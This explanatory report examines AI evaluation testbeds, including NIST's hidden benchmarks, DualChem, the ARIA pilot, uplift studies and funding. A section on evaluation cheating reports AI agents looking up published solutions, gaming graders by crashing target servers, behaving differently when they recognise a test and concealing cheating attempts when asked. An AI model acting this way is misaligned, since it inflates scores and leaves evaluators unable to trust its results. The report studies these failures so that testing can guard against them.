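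| Public safety | Decide whether three video frames show a public safety event | 3,000 | 0.07 (0.03–0.10) | 1.00 |

The scores come from NIST's *AITE Test Results*, and the last column is calculated from NIST's formulas. NIST's *Quantum Dot Control* (2026) defines the first score as the average squared error over the three possible states. A program that always gave each state a one-third chance would score at most ((2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)²)/3, or 0.22. The genomics score is the average of two error rates, so a program that always gave the same answer would score 0.50.

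The example model therefore scored lower on the first two tests than a program that used no images. This is probably not due to chance, because both intervals exclude the program's score. The model may be poor at these tasks, or it may have misinterpreted the instructions. Outsiders can't tell which without seeing some of the questions and answers.

The public safety score is puzzling for another reason. NIST's *Public Safety Visual Event Recognition* (2026) sets the cost of a false alarm at 20 times that of a missed event and assumes that 1% of cases are real events. The score is then

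missed-event rate + 20 × (0.99/0.01) × false-alarm rate

which multiplies the false-alarm rate by 1,980. Even one false alarm in 3,000 trials would add at least 0.66 to the score. The example model's 0.07 is possible only if it raised no false alarms at all and missed about 7% of events, or if NIST used different weights from those it published. It is also odd for a public safety test to treat a false alarm as so much worse than a missed emergency. If the two costs were the other way round, the multiplier would be about 5. NIST could clear this up by publishing both error rates, without revealing a single image.

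On 14 August 2026 the results page still listed only one system, "Example Model 1", which NIST's *AITE Overview* describes as open source and released in autumn 2025. Under the road map NIST (2026) published on 24 July, the public leaderboard will name each eligible model and give its scores with measures of uncertainty. NIST also plans to post results for every submitted system, which should stop companies from publicising only their good results.

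NIST calculates its intervals by bootstrapping, which usually means drawing trials from the test at random with replacement, recalculating the score, and repeating this many times to see how much the score varies. The public safety frames come from scripted videos, but the specification does not give the number. If there were only a few videos, the interval would be too narrow, as with questions that share a source.

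The road map has four phases:

1. NIST accepts a very limited number of further tests and models, mainly to practise working with outside groups.
2. It accepts a small number and widens the range of tasks and evaluation methods.
3. It accepts a large number and scales up the programme.
4. It keeps growing and adapts to new needs.

None of the phases has a date, because the timing depends on capacity and interest. The eventual aim is hundreds of tests. NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting similar performance on new data or tasks until there are many more than three tests.

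Any model that works with AITE's programming interface and meets its criteria can take part, and NIST protects both data and models as controlled unclassified information. The FAQs do not specify whether a developer must hand over its model's weights or can let NIST reach the model on the developer's servers. If NIST sends its images to a company's servers, the company could keep copies, and the test would no longer be blind for that company's next model. NIST could require developers to delete the images, but verifying the deletion would be hard. Running the model on NIST's machines avoids this problem, though some companies will refuse to hand over their weights.

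### DualChem

The NIST centre has taken a different approach to hidden data by partnering with a company, Scale AI, which published the partnership's first benchmark, DualChem, on 28 October 2026. DualChem covers chemistry questions whose answers could have both beneficial and harmful uses. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), experts curated its 600 questions and reviewers with doctoral-level expertise checked them.

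Scale tested about 30 leading models. Accuracy was generally about 50%, and the best model reached roughly 67%. The models often assessed the seriousness of a question's risks differently from the experts. They also answered most of the questions that they identified as open to misuse.

If the questions are representative, the simple formula gives a margin of error of about 3.8 points either way for a score of 67%. The gap between typical and top models is therefore probably real, but DualChem can't reliably rank two models that are a few points apart.

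Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, said it was essential that models had never seen the questions and that the data stayed held out. This is a good reason to trust that memorisation did not inflate the scores, but it does not rule out other faults. A top score of 67% could mean that the questions are hard or that some answers in the key are wrong, and only people with access to the questions can find out which. Scale also built the test, ran it and reported the results, so an outside check would be useful.

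### Secrecy and transparency

A hidden test is neither transparent nor replicable in the usual sense, although the TEST AI Act defines a testbed as being both. NIST can rerun an AITE test on its own machines to measure repeatability, but a laboratory without the data can't, so nobody can estimate how much results would differ between laboratories. *M-GATE* (2026), which introduces a language benchmark with private questions, also acknowledges that others can't replicate a specific score and have to rely on the published method, some examples and evidence from human checks.

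A hidden test can contain many errors. Public benchmarks contain errors too, but anyone can look for them. Epoch AI has made public only twelve problems from FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12 more, together 42% of the set. Models had been scored on the faulty version between the benchmark's announcement in November 2024 and these corrections.

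Publishing sample questions is the easiest remedy. Samples show outsiders the format and let other laboratories check that their software works. They can also indicate the test's quality if the organisers choose them at random. If 42% of a test's problems are faulty, the chance that twelve random ones are all sound is 0.58¹², or about 0.1%. However, organisers are more likely to pick good illustrations, which makes the test look better than it is. A testbed should draw its samples at random from the finished set and exclude them from scoring.

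An independent audit goes further because the auditors can read the hidden questions under a confidentiality agreement. A random sample can be enough. If auditors checked 60 of DualChem's 600 questions, chosen at random, and found no errors, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the questions were faulty. They could also do a small test of reproducibility by running one model on the hidden set, following only the written method. Readers still have to trust the auditors, and every extra person with access makes a leak more likely.

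The documentation for AITE describes uneven checks across its datasets, which suggests where an audit should start. Four experts independently inspected all the labelled quantum diagrams. For genomics, NIST's *Human Genome Variant Curation* (2026) mentions only spot checks by an expert, although earlier work had validated the approach. The public safety specification describes people watching and labelling the videos but does not report how often they agreed.

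Retiring questions gives outsiders full access after a delay. The host uses a set for perhaps a year, then publishes it with every model's answers so that anyone can recheck the old scores. The host has to keep producing new questions, as LiveBench and LiveCodeBench do by collecting recent ones, according to *Uncheatable Eval* (2026). As with any new version of a test, the host should run a few fixed open-weight models on both the old and new sets. Retirement would suit the quantum images well but not DualChem, because some of its questions may be sensitive however old they are.

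Secure computation could let outsiders analyse the data without seeing it. In March 2026 the NIST centre signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for this purpose. NIST's *Announcement* (2026) describes the aim as rigorous evaluation even when the data, models or benchmarks must stay confidential. In a simple version, the benefits office keeps its questions on its own server. An outside statistician sends the office a program that recalculates the chatbots' scores, and the office approves it, runs it and returns only the results.

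Blind testing is a good way to check the calculations and could eventually help with models that developers won't hand over. It is less useful for checking validity, because the statistician can't judge whether a question is ambiguous without reading it. The office would also have to restrict requests, because someone who could submit guesses and see the score for each question could work out the answer key. The agreement is for research, so it isn't yet evidence that the approach works in routine testing.

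A second hidden set can reveal whether the first has leaked. OpenAI commissioned 300 FrontierMath problems and has access to the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes a plan for a holdout of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive only the statements. A much higher score on the other 250 would raise suspicion of a leak. For a model that solved about half the problems overall, the scores would have to differ by about 15 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The holdout would also be weaker than a fully hidden set, because a developer with the problem statements could work out the solutions itself.

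Epoch AI admitted that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. A testbed should publish a list of everyone with access to its hidden data, which takes almost no effort and reveals none of the questions.

Auditing a blind test before its first use and publishing it after it is retired would probably do the most to reconcile secrecy with transparency. The audit can catch errors in the answer key before anyone relies on the scores, and publication lets outsiders check the auditors' work. Where publication is too dangerous, as it may be for DualChem, the audit needs to be larger, and someone other than the benchmark's builder should choose the auditors.

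### What secrecy does not prevent

Keeping questions out of training data doesn't stop an AI agent from cheating during the test. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman describe how NIST's centre searched the records of its own past evaluations for cheating. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluators built it. This can invalidate a score whether or not the agent knew it was breaking a rule, as NIST's *Background* explains.

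Some agents found the answer during the test, which the centre calls solution contamination. On Cybench, they searched the internet for published walkthroughs of the hacking exercises. On SWE-bench Verified, they looked up later versions of the software in which developers had already fixed the bug. Keeping the questions secret helps against the first kind of search but not necessarily the second, because the solution to a secret programming task may still be online if the task is based on public software.

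Other agents satisfied the grader without doing the task (grader gaming). In the centre's version of CVE-Bench, agents were supposed to exploit a particular weakness in a server, but some got credit for crashing it with a flood of requests. Such cases made up at least 4.8% of the benchmark's records, so the average success rate was at least 4.8 percentage points too high. On Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, each type of cheating made up 0.3% of records or less. All these figures are minimums because the search may have missed some cases.

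Cheating can distort a comparison between agents even if its average effect on scores is small. An agent that crashes servers may outscore one that follows the intention of the task, even though the second is better at finding weaknesses. The effect is not always small, since Scale AI found that models' performance dropped by about 15% when it blocked access to a website hosting many benchmarks. CyberScoop reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found attempts to cheat in every model it tested for this behaviour in 2026, and that asking the models did not reliably reveal these attempts.

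Grading rules can also leak into training data, which makes a pass on the affected tasks weaker evidence of skill. Terminal-Bench 4.0 checks agents' work with tests that are not part of their instructions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that rules from those tests appeared in Kimi-K3.1-Pro's output on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 for its predecessor. In one task, the instructions asked for a harmony in the style of Bach, and the model's output listed all four vocal ranges that the grader checks. An automatic judge identified these cases, and a few could reflect ordinary knowledge, since music textbooks also give vocal ranges.

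The centre now runs its programming tests offline and limits internet access in its hacking tests. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* also recommends stating the rules clearly, reviewing records with AI tools, and marking an attempt as failed if it breaks the rules. A measurement standard needs to specify these choices, because two laboratories with different internet rules would measure different things. For example, the centre found that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others ran it without.

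AITE's first tests give a model few ways to cheat like this, because it only looks at images and gives a short answer. The risk will grow if NIST adds tasks for agents, and secrecy would then make cheating harder to catch. When people discovered that agents could find fixes in SWE-bench's stored code history, outsiders could check earlier results because its organisers had published the records. A testbed with hidden tasks can still allow some of these checks by publishing complete records for a representative sample of tasks and using the rest for the official score.

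## Tests with people and in realistic settings

A benefits chatbot can score well on secret test questions without cheating and still work poorly in the office that buys it. External validity depends on how closely a test matches real use, and controlled tests differ from real use in several ways. Claimants forget to mention facts that a question writer would include, such as the date they lost their job. An adviser with four minutes per call may read out the first paragraph of an answer and miss the exception in the second. The chatbot may have searched a fixed copy of the rules during the test, whereas the office connects it to a live database that sometimes fails. The stakes are also higher in real use, where a wrong answer could cost a claimant a month's payment. Some models can also recognise that they are being tested and may behave differently, which makes their results weaker evidence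 of how they will behave in real use.

Making a test more realistic usually reduces the testers' control over it. If fifty claimants type their own questions, no two chatbots get the same ones, and a difference in scores may come from the claimants. Giving every chatbot the same questions makes the comparison fair but removes the messy wording that made the test realistic. One compromise is to test the same system at several levels of realism and check whether the results agree.

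### The ARIA pilot

NIST took this approach in Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a programme it launched in May 2024. NIST's *ARIA Application Teams Orientation* calls it a "research testbed" whose results may inform measurement methods and metrics, so its aims are close to those of the TEST AI Act. Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, according to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. All the applications were text chatbots, and the pilot used three scenarios:

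| Scenario | What a user wants | What the scenario stands for | Fixed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Information about a series without its plot twists | Protecting private, proprietary or dangerous information | 3 |
| Meal Planner | A meal that fits their diet or preferences | Risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias | 8 |
| Pathfinder | A travel plan | False information stated with confidence | 5 |

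The details in the table come from the full report, NIST (2025). The scenarios are proxies for real risks. NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* explains that a proxy can mimic a real problem while keeping the measurement consistent and reusable. Using a proxy also spares testers from handling dangerous material. However, a chatbot might protect the ending of a TV series well but medical records badly, so testers need separate evidence that the proxy reflects the real risk.

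NIST tested the applications at three levels. In *model testing*, an engineer typically ran the fixed prompts, such as a request for a Fourth of July barbecue menu for a guest with coeliac disease. In *red-teaming*, people tried to make an application break its guardrails, for example by getting it to give driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. An application could break a guardrail by releasing prohibited information or withholding permitted information. In *field testing*, people used the applications for as long as they liked and then filled in a questionnaire.

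Field testing was the most realistic of the three, but it still fell short of ordinary use. People were asked to "suppose" they wanted to plan a meal, and did not have to cook or eat it. Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024), in *The NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan*, fairly call these "pseudo-real world conditions". Each session also paired one person with one application, so the tests could not show how people behave collectively, which NIST had said its test environments would examine.

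The pilot was small. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the programme's measurement method, reports results that included the views of 51 red-teamers and only 19 field testers. An early NIST overview had anticipated field tests with several thousand people.

### What the pilot found

Seven annotators labelled 508 conversations, and four of them judged risks. They made 741 judgements on whether an application had broken a guardrail, answering yes in 185, no in 445 and "unable to determine" in 111. They could not decide in 15% of cases, even though the guardrails concerned things like TV plots and recipes. Excluding those cases, they found a violation in 29% of judgements. In a separate set of 267 "calibrated" judgements, the share was 18%. The two sets may cover different conversations, so calibration may not explain the whole difference. Anyone quoting a violation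 rate from the pilot should say which set it came from.

NIST combined the annotators' labels and the testers' questionnaire answers into a score called the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx), which runs from 0 to 10, with higher numbers meaning more risk. It calculates the score with a measurement tree, a structure in which each number summarises the numbers below it. For the travel application, for instance, the annotators' labels for red-teaming averaged 3.52 and the red-teamers' own answers 2.24, so the score for that level was their mean, 2.88. The overall score is the highest of the three levels. NIST gives example scores for three of the seven applications:

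| Application | Model testing | Red-teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Pathfinder | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B, TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C, Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications, because each had a different task. Comparing the levels within a row is more useful. Measured risk was lowest with the fixed prompts in A and B, but highest with them in C. If this pattern is real, a standard could not simply add a safety margin to laboratory results, because those results would sometimes already overstate the risk.

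Greenberg and colleagues suggest three explanations for the meal planner's results. Users may have missed problems that annotators spotted, the model may perform poorly on single automated prompts, or the prompts may not resemble the way people plan meals. The first can't be the whole explanation, because annotators also read the field conversations and gave them a lower risk score than model testing on four of the five questions they answered for both. The exception was the question about out-of-date information. Chance is a fourth possible explanation, because the high scores in model testing came from small samples.

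The overall score also depends heavily on how the tree combines its parts. Averaging the three levels instead of taking the highest would lower C's score from 6.30 to 4.16. Taking the highest is cautious because two good results can't hide a bad one, but the score then comes from the level with the fewest observations. NIST faced a similar problem in its face recognition tests when it had to summarise many error rates in one number.

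Other features also limit what the pilot can contribute to a standard. NIST decided which questions counted towards the score after testing ended, but plans to do so during the design stage in future. The scores have no margins of error, so Greenberg and colleagues use them to describe applications rather than rank them. The pilot scored only validity and reliability, although the full CoRIx design has ten dimensions, according to JD Supra's *NIST Releases Overview of its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*.

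The pilot's main contribution was a procedure that other organisations can try. In September 2026 NIST followed the pilot with a planning manual setting out the elements of an ARIA-style evaluation. Mark Przybocki of NIST argues in GovCIO's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that human testers can reveal effects "not known ahead of time". This is a good reason to include people even in a small study, because a single unexpected failure can show that a test has left something out.

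### Uplift studies

ARIA had no group of people working without AI, so it couldn't measure how much the AI helped. A field tester who was happy with a meal plan might have done just as well with a cookbook. Uplift studies measure this difference by comparing people who have an AI system with similar people who don't. Researchers use them to find out whether AI improves work and whether it helps people do something dangerous.

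NIST's centre for advanced AI released a draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SP 2400-801), on 24 November 2026. The draft is open for comment until 22 February 2027. The International Network's July guidance left out uplift studies, so official advice on them is new.

The benefits office would have to settle four things before testing whether a chatbot helps its advisers make correct decisions about entitlement.

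The *comparison group* should have the tools that advisers normally use, such as the rule book and a search engine. Giving this group no tools would exaggerate the chatbot's value. If the office is considering an upgrade from an older chatbot, the comparison group should use the older one.

*Assignment* should be random. If advisers could choose, the most eager or skilled might pick the chatbot, and the office would mistake their ability for a benefit of the chatbot. Advisers who sit together may also share answers, so it can be better to assign whole offices, as long as each group has several. With only one office per group, a difference between the managers would look like an effect of the chatbot.

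Some people in the comparison group may use AI anyway, perhaps on their phones. If the chatbot raises the share of correct decisions from 70% to 80%, and a fifth of the comparison group use it with the same benefit, that group will get 72% right. The measured uplift will then be eight percentage points instead of ten.

The *outcome* should be something the office cares about, such as the share of decisions that an expert judges correct without knowing which group the adviser was in. Asking advisers whether the chatbot helped is cheaper but measures only their opinion of it. The office should also record the time taken, because a small gain in accuracy may not be worth twice the time.

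The *sample size* depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. If each adviser makes one decision, the number needed in each group is

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of correct decisions without and with the chatbot. As in the earlier calculation for comparing two chatbots, 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

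| Correct without the chatbot | Correct with it | Advisers in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90% | 59 |
| 70% | 80% | 291 |
| 70% | 75% | 1,249 |

Halving the difference from 20 points to ten multiplies the number of advisers needed by about five. The secret users would also increase that number. If they raised the comparison group to 72% correct, the office would need 444 advisers in each group instead of 291.

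Giving each adviser several cases reduces the number of advisers needed, but decisions by the same adviser tend to resemble each other, as test questions from one source do. If each adviser handles ten cases and the correlation between one adviser's decisions is 0.2, the office must multiply the number of decisions by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2, or 2.8. To detect the ten-point difference, each group then needs 814 decisions, or 82 advisers. Adding more cases per adviser would help less and less, and even with an unlimited number, the office would still need nearly 60 advisers in each group.

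A study like this takes months to organise, and by the time it ends the supplier may have replaced the model. Advisers also get better at using a chatbot, or learn to trust it too much, so a result from their first week may not hold a year later. The comparison group's tools change too. If its search engine starts giving AI answers, the uplift from the chatbot may shrink even though the chatbot hasn't changed. An uplift result should come with the model's version, the dates, the participants' experience and a list of what the comparison group could use.

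Uplift can also vary from place to place. *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins* (Chetty, Fogel and colleagues, 2026) estimated the effects of US job training programmes on earnings and found that they differed substantially between locations and over time, even within the same programme. The uplift from an AI system that depends on local rules and staff could easily vary in the same way. A careful trial in one office would then give good evidence about that office but weaker evidence about others.

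### The TEVV-Athlon framework

If results depend so much on local conditions, each organisation could design its own assessment. NIST's draft AI 200-2, released in August 2026 and open for comment until 6 October, describes a framework for doing this, called TEVV-Athlon. ANSI presents it as an alternative to "one-size-fits-all tests". The framework covers AI ranging from simple statistical models to agents.

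The framework has four stages, which take an organisation from its objectives to a customised assessment called a TEVV-Athlon. NIST describes the assessment as a set of *events* and *tools* that produce data on *blocks*, which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. The draft includes a worked example and practical guidance on running the assessment.

For the benefits office, the objective might be to make fewer wrong decisions without slowing the service down. Its assessment could look something like this:

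| Event | Tool | Block |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot answers 500 written questions | An answer key and a marking script | Accuracy of advice |
| Testers try to extract invented claimants' records | A program that searches the answers for those records | Protection of personal data |
| Advisers use the chatbot for two weeks | Case logs and a questionnaire | Correct decisions and time per case |

The office has more control over the first event, but the third is more realistic. If the chatbot does well on the written questions but the advisers' decisions don't improve, the office knows to look at how the advisers use it. The office needs both tests because a benchmark alone wouldn't show that decisions had failed to improve, and a trial alone wouldn't show whether the chatbot or the advisers were at fault.

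### Comparing tailored assessments

A standard is supposed to make results comparable, but letting every organisation build its own test seems to make them less comparable. Two agencies could both report that a chatbot passed its TEVV-Athlon even though they tested different things and set different pass marks. Even in the ARIA pilot, where the three example applications were scored on the same scale in the same programme, NIST warns that comparing the scores is meaningless.

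Assessments that differ as a whole can still be compared on the parts they share. With the ASTM tests for rescue robots, for example, a fire department that needs robots for collapsed buildings can pick different tests from one that works on water, but if both pick the same stair-climbing test, they can compare those results directly. NIST plans a similar division between a general framework and detailed standards in its TEVV zero draft.

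Greenberg and colleagues give a mathematical condition for comparing whole assessments. Two measurement trees must have the same structure and summarise their data in the same way, and the results of each summary must have some order. One tree then ranks at or below another only if its value is no higher at every point in the tree. This ordering is partial because some pairs have no ranking. For example, if system X has less risk than Y on accuracy but more on privacy, neither ranks below the other.

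That rule keeps trade-offs visible, but it will rarely produce a ranking when the trees are large. Even if the travel and TV applications had done the same task, the rule would not rank their trees. The travel application scored lower at all three levels, but annotators gave its field conversations a worse score for response quality (2.57 against 1.67). Buyers would still have to choose, and will usually do so by deciding which parts matter most.

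The second answer seems right as long as organisations compare the parts rather than the totals. A standards body could require a small common core for each type of use, perhaps one set of questions and one privacy test with fixed marking rules, and let agencies add whatever else they need. Without the core, tailored assessments would help the organisations that run them but would add little to a measurement standard.

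### European facilities and Singapore's pilot

The European Union and Singapore have both gone further than ARIA in testing real products in real settings, though neither's main aim was to develop measurement methods.

The EU's Testing and Experimentation Facilities started work in January 2023. Four of them cover particular sectors: agriculture and food, healthcare, manufacturing, and smart cities. Companies test nearly market-ready products at sites such as farms, hospitals and production lines. A firm with a weeding robot, for example, can try it on actual crops and get help with technical and legal questions. The facilities' main purpose is to help these firms, many of them small, reach the market.

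This gives the facilities a steady supply of realistic cases, which would also be useful in a testbed for standards. But a test designed around one company's robot may not help much in comparing that robot with another company's. A separate group, a joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, develops the European standards meant to support the AI Act. The facilities could supply that committee with evidence, but they can succeed as a service to companies without doing so.

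Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot tested generative AI applications in the first half of 2025. The AI Verify Foundation and the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, matched 16 specialist testing firms with 17 organisations that were using the technology. The testers examined whole applications, from fields including healthcare and finance, instead of only the models inside them.

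Teams in the pilot had to work out which risks mattered for their own application, and they seldom found existing test data that suited it. Looking at intermediate steps, such as which documents an application had retrieved, often helped explain a bad answer. Testers used language models as judges but found that this required care and human checks. Singapore used these lessons to draft a starter kit for testing applications based on language models, and the pilot led to a continuing testing programme.

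| | EU facilities | Singapore's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| What they test | AI products and robots close to market | Generative AI applications already in use or about to be |
| Who takes part | Companies and specialist test sites | Organisations using AI, matched with testing firms |
| Main result | Testing services for individual companies | Practical lessons and draft testing guidance |

Singapore came closer to producing a method. Its starter kit can tell people what to test and how to begin, but it is far from a specification with a known uncertainty. The pilot generally gave each application to one testing firm, so it could not show whether a second firm would have reached the same conclusion. Having a second firm test even five of the 17 applications would have provided some evidence of reproducibility at fairly modest cost.

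### Field evidence in a standard

Field evidence is most useful at the beginning and end of developing a standard. At the beginning, it can show which tasks people bring to a system and which errors hurt them. If the benefits office finds that claimants often ask about two payments at once, the written questions should include such cases. At the end, it can show whether systems that score well on the finished test also get good results in practice.

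A field trial is less suitable as the standard procedure. No laboratory can repeat the same two weeks in the same office, with the same claimants and the same news about benefit cuts. Privacy law may also prevent the office from sharing the conversations. Trials are also poor at finding rare failures. If the office checks 300 conversations and finds no seriously harmful advice, it can be about 95% confident only that the rate is below 1%. In an office with 100,000 enquiries a year, a rate just under 1% would mean nearly 1,000 harmful answers. Red-teaming is better for finding such failures, but it doesn't show how often they would occur.

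Field tests could be most valuable to a testbed as a way to estimate how wrong its laboratory results tend to be. Chetty and colleagues did something similar for job training. They used 37 randomised trials to estimate the typical error of a cheap method that used tax records and machine learning to predict what trainees would have earned without a programme. The error was comparable to that of the trials themselves, so they could apply the method to places that had never had a trial.

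Suppose a laboratory test predicts that a chatbot will raise correct decisions by ten points, and trials in five offices find gains of 3, 4, 7, 9 and 12 points. The laboratory result was three points too high on average. The typical size of the error, calculated as the square root of the average squared error, is

√((7² + 6² + 3² + 1² + 2²)/5) ≈ 4.4 points

Part of this comes from chance in the trials, so the true figure for the laboratory test would be somewhat smaller. Five offices are also too few for a precise estimate. Still, a buyer would learn more about external validity from a standard that included "laboratory results have typically differed from field results by about four points" than from a general warning that performance may vary. The testbed would have to keep running a few trials after publishing the method, to update the estimate as models and working habits changed.

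## What an institution needs to run a testbed

A testbed that keeps running field trials after it publishes a method needs a host that will still have money, staff and access to models several years later. This is hard to arrange. In the US, for example, NIST's centre for advanced AI has changed its name twice and its mandate once since 2023, and in mid-November 2026 Congress still hadn't settled the centre's budget for the fiscal year that began in October.

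### Legal mandate and continuity

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute at NIST in late 2023 to help carry out an executive order from President Biden. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and that June his Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into CAISI. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* made it the main contact in government for companies that want their commercial AI tested, and gave it six tasks:

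- write guidelines on measuring and improving AI security, and help industry develop voluntary standards
- make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that could threaten national security
- assess US and foreign systems and the state of international competition
- look for security weaknesses and foreign influence in adversaries' systems
- coordinate evaluation work with other agencies
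- represent US interests abroad, including against foreign regulation that the government considers unnecessary

The change to CAISSI in autumn 2026 made much less difference. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six tasks almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". Only the first task has much to do with measurement standards, and it focuses on security, one of the eight properties in the TEST AI Act.

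The centre's leadership has changed more often than its tasks. Chris Fall became director in April 2026 and resigned in July, leaving NIST's director, Arvind Raman, temporarily in charge. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports a department official as saying that everyone had understood Fall's appointment to be interim. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. The reason given was poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

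Changes like these probably do more harm to standards than to ordinary testing, because standards take longer to develop. The centre evaluated models with its British counterpart before and after the 2025 change of mandate, and each project took weeks or months. The international standard on differences between groups in biometrics came out almost five years after NIST's report, and the one on residual stress took 23 years. A new director who wants quick results can easily drop a half-finished comparison between laboratories, and outside laboratories may hesitate to join one if they expect this.

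NIST could reduce the risk by basing the testbed in its Information Technology Laboratory, which runs ARIA, and using the centre mainly to get access to models. The laboratory also depends on yearly budgets and political priorities, but it has much longer experience of this kind of work. A partner outside the government could also hold a copy of the written method and the results, so that someone else could continue the work.

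A new law may not be necessary to start. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that existing US law on performance measurement, evidence-based policy and procurement already provides the mandate and authority for more rigorous AI evaluation. But that authority doesn't oblige anyone to finish the work. The House Science Committee has unanimously approved a bill that would establish the centre in law, which would make it harder to abolish. The bill would also rename it again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation, Roll Call reports.

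### The AI Action Plan and the NIST AI Consortium

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommends more than 90 actions and names NIST in over 25 of them. Slides from NIST (2026) list those about evaluation. NIST is to support the science of measuring AI, publish guidance to help agencies run their own evaluations, and hold meetings at least twice a year where people share what they have learned. It is also to launch sector-specific efforts to develop national standards and measure how much AI raises productivity on realistic tasks.

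The sector work is the closest to a testbed programme. By March, NIST was designing pilot projects in manufacturing and cybersecurity to inform standards, and was holding round tables on obstacles to using AI in healthcare, education and finance. A pilot with a factory or hospital would have a customer with a use for the result, which the TEST AI Act doesn't guarantee.

Other tasks in the plan could make NIST look less neutral. The plan calls for research on whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points, and for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI risk framework. The centre's task list also refers to ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards. A government is entitled to set such priorities, but laboratories abroad have to trust the host before they adopt its methods. NIST could best answer their doubts by letting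 foreign laboratories repeat the tests and publish what they find.

Under the plan, NIST is also to convene its AI Consortium to develop new measurement science. The consortium began as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, with more than 200 organisations, and had over 290 by March 2026, when NIST was planning to redesign it. Jake Taylor, who helped to set up the institute, thinks this part of the original design worked. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026), he credits the consortium with spreading norms on child safety, biological defence and the labelling of synthetic material through the industry. The consortium would be a good place to recruit five or more laboratories for a comparison. But developers also belong to it, so the members shouldn't decide as a group whether a method has failed.

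### Funding

Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion for the 2026 fiscal year. Its instructions on AI, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, call for "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement science, of which "up to" $10 million is for the centre. Congress therefore set a minimum for NIST's AI work as a whole but not for the centre. Even if NIST spent all $55 million on the Action Plan's 25 or more actions, it would have only about $2 million for each.

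Requests for AI money have varied a great deal from year to year:

| Fiscal year | Stage | What it would do or did |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Request, March 2024 | Add $47.7 million and 44 positions for AI research, testing and standards |
| 2026 | Request, June 2025 | Increase no NIST programme |
| 2026 | Law, January 2026 | Provide at least $55 million for AI, with up to $10 million of it for the centre |
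| 2027 | Request, 2026 | Raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million |

The first two rows come from the budget submissions of NIST (2024) and NIST (2025), and the last from *NIST Budget Update*, by Gates and Szakal (2026). The 2027 request would more than double the centre's budget but cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, or about 14%. The House version would cut the laboratories slightly more, to $725.4 million. NIST says it would protect AI within the smaller total. But a testbed also draws on statisticians and experts in other fields, who may work in the programmes that lose money.

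Members of the House asked for full funding of NIST's AI work in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026) was still a committee draft on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year it was meant to fund. When Congress passes appropriations late, agencies usually operate on stopgap funding, which generally can't pay for new programmes. A testbed due to open in October could easily be delayed by several months.

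A modest testbed does not need a very large budget. If a member of staff costs $300,000 a year including overheads, a team of ten costs $3 million a year. That would be 27% of the centre's present budget but only 11% of the budget requested for 2027. Having funding for several consecutive years matters more than the amount, since a comparison between laboratories is worth little if the second round never happens. A host could set aside enough money to finish each study before starting it, even if this means running fewer studies.

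### Staff and computing power

The budget presentation doesn't include the centre's headcount. NIST's request for 44 extra positions in 2024 gives some idea of what it thought it needed for AI across the agency, but little idea of present staffing. Taylor describes the institute's original team as small and excellent. In March 2026 NIST asked its outside advisory committee how it could recruit talented AI researchers faster, which suggests that hiring is still a problem. The House bill would limit the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could employ. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, proposed removing the limit, then withdrew the amendment because the right number wasn't clear.

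A testbed needs a wider mix of skills than a laboratory that only runs benchmarks. For the benefits chatbot, it would need an expert in benefits law to check the answer key, a statistician to plan the comparison, and engineers to keep the software the same at every site. Some of these people could work part-time or come from the agency that uses the chatbot. At least two people should know each part of the method so that testing can continue if one of them leaves, for example to join an AI company.

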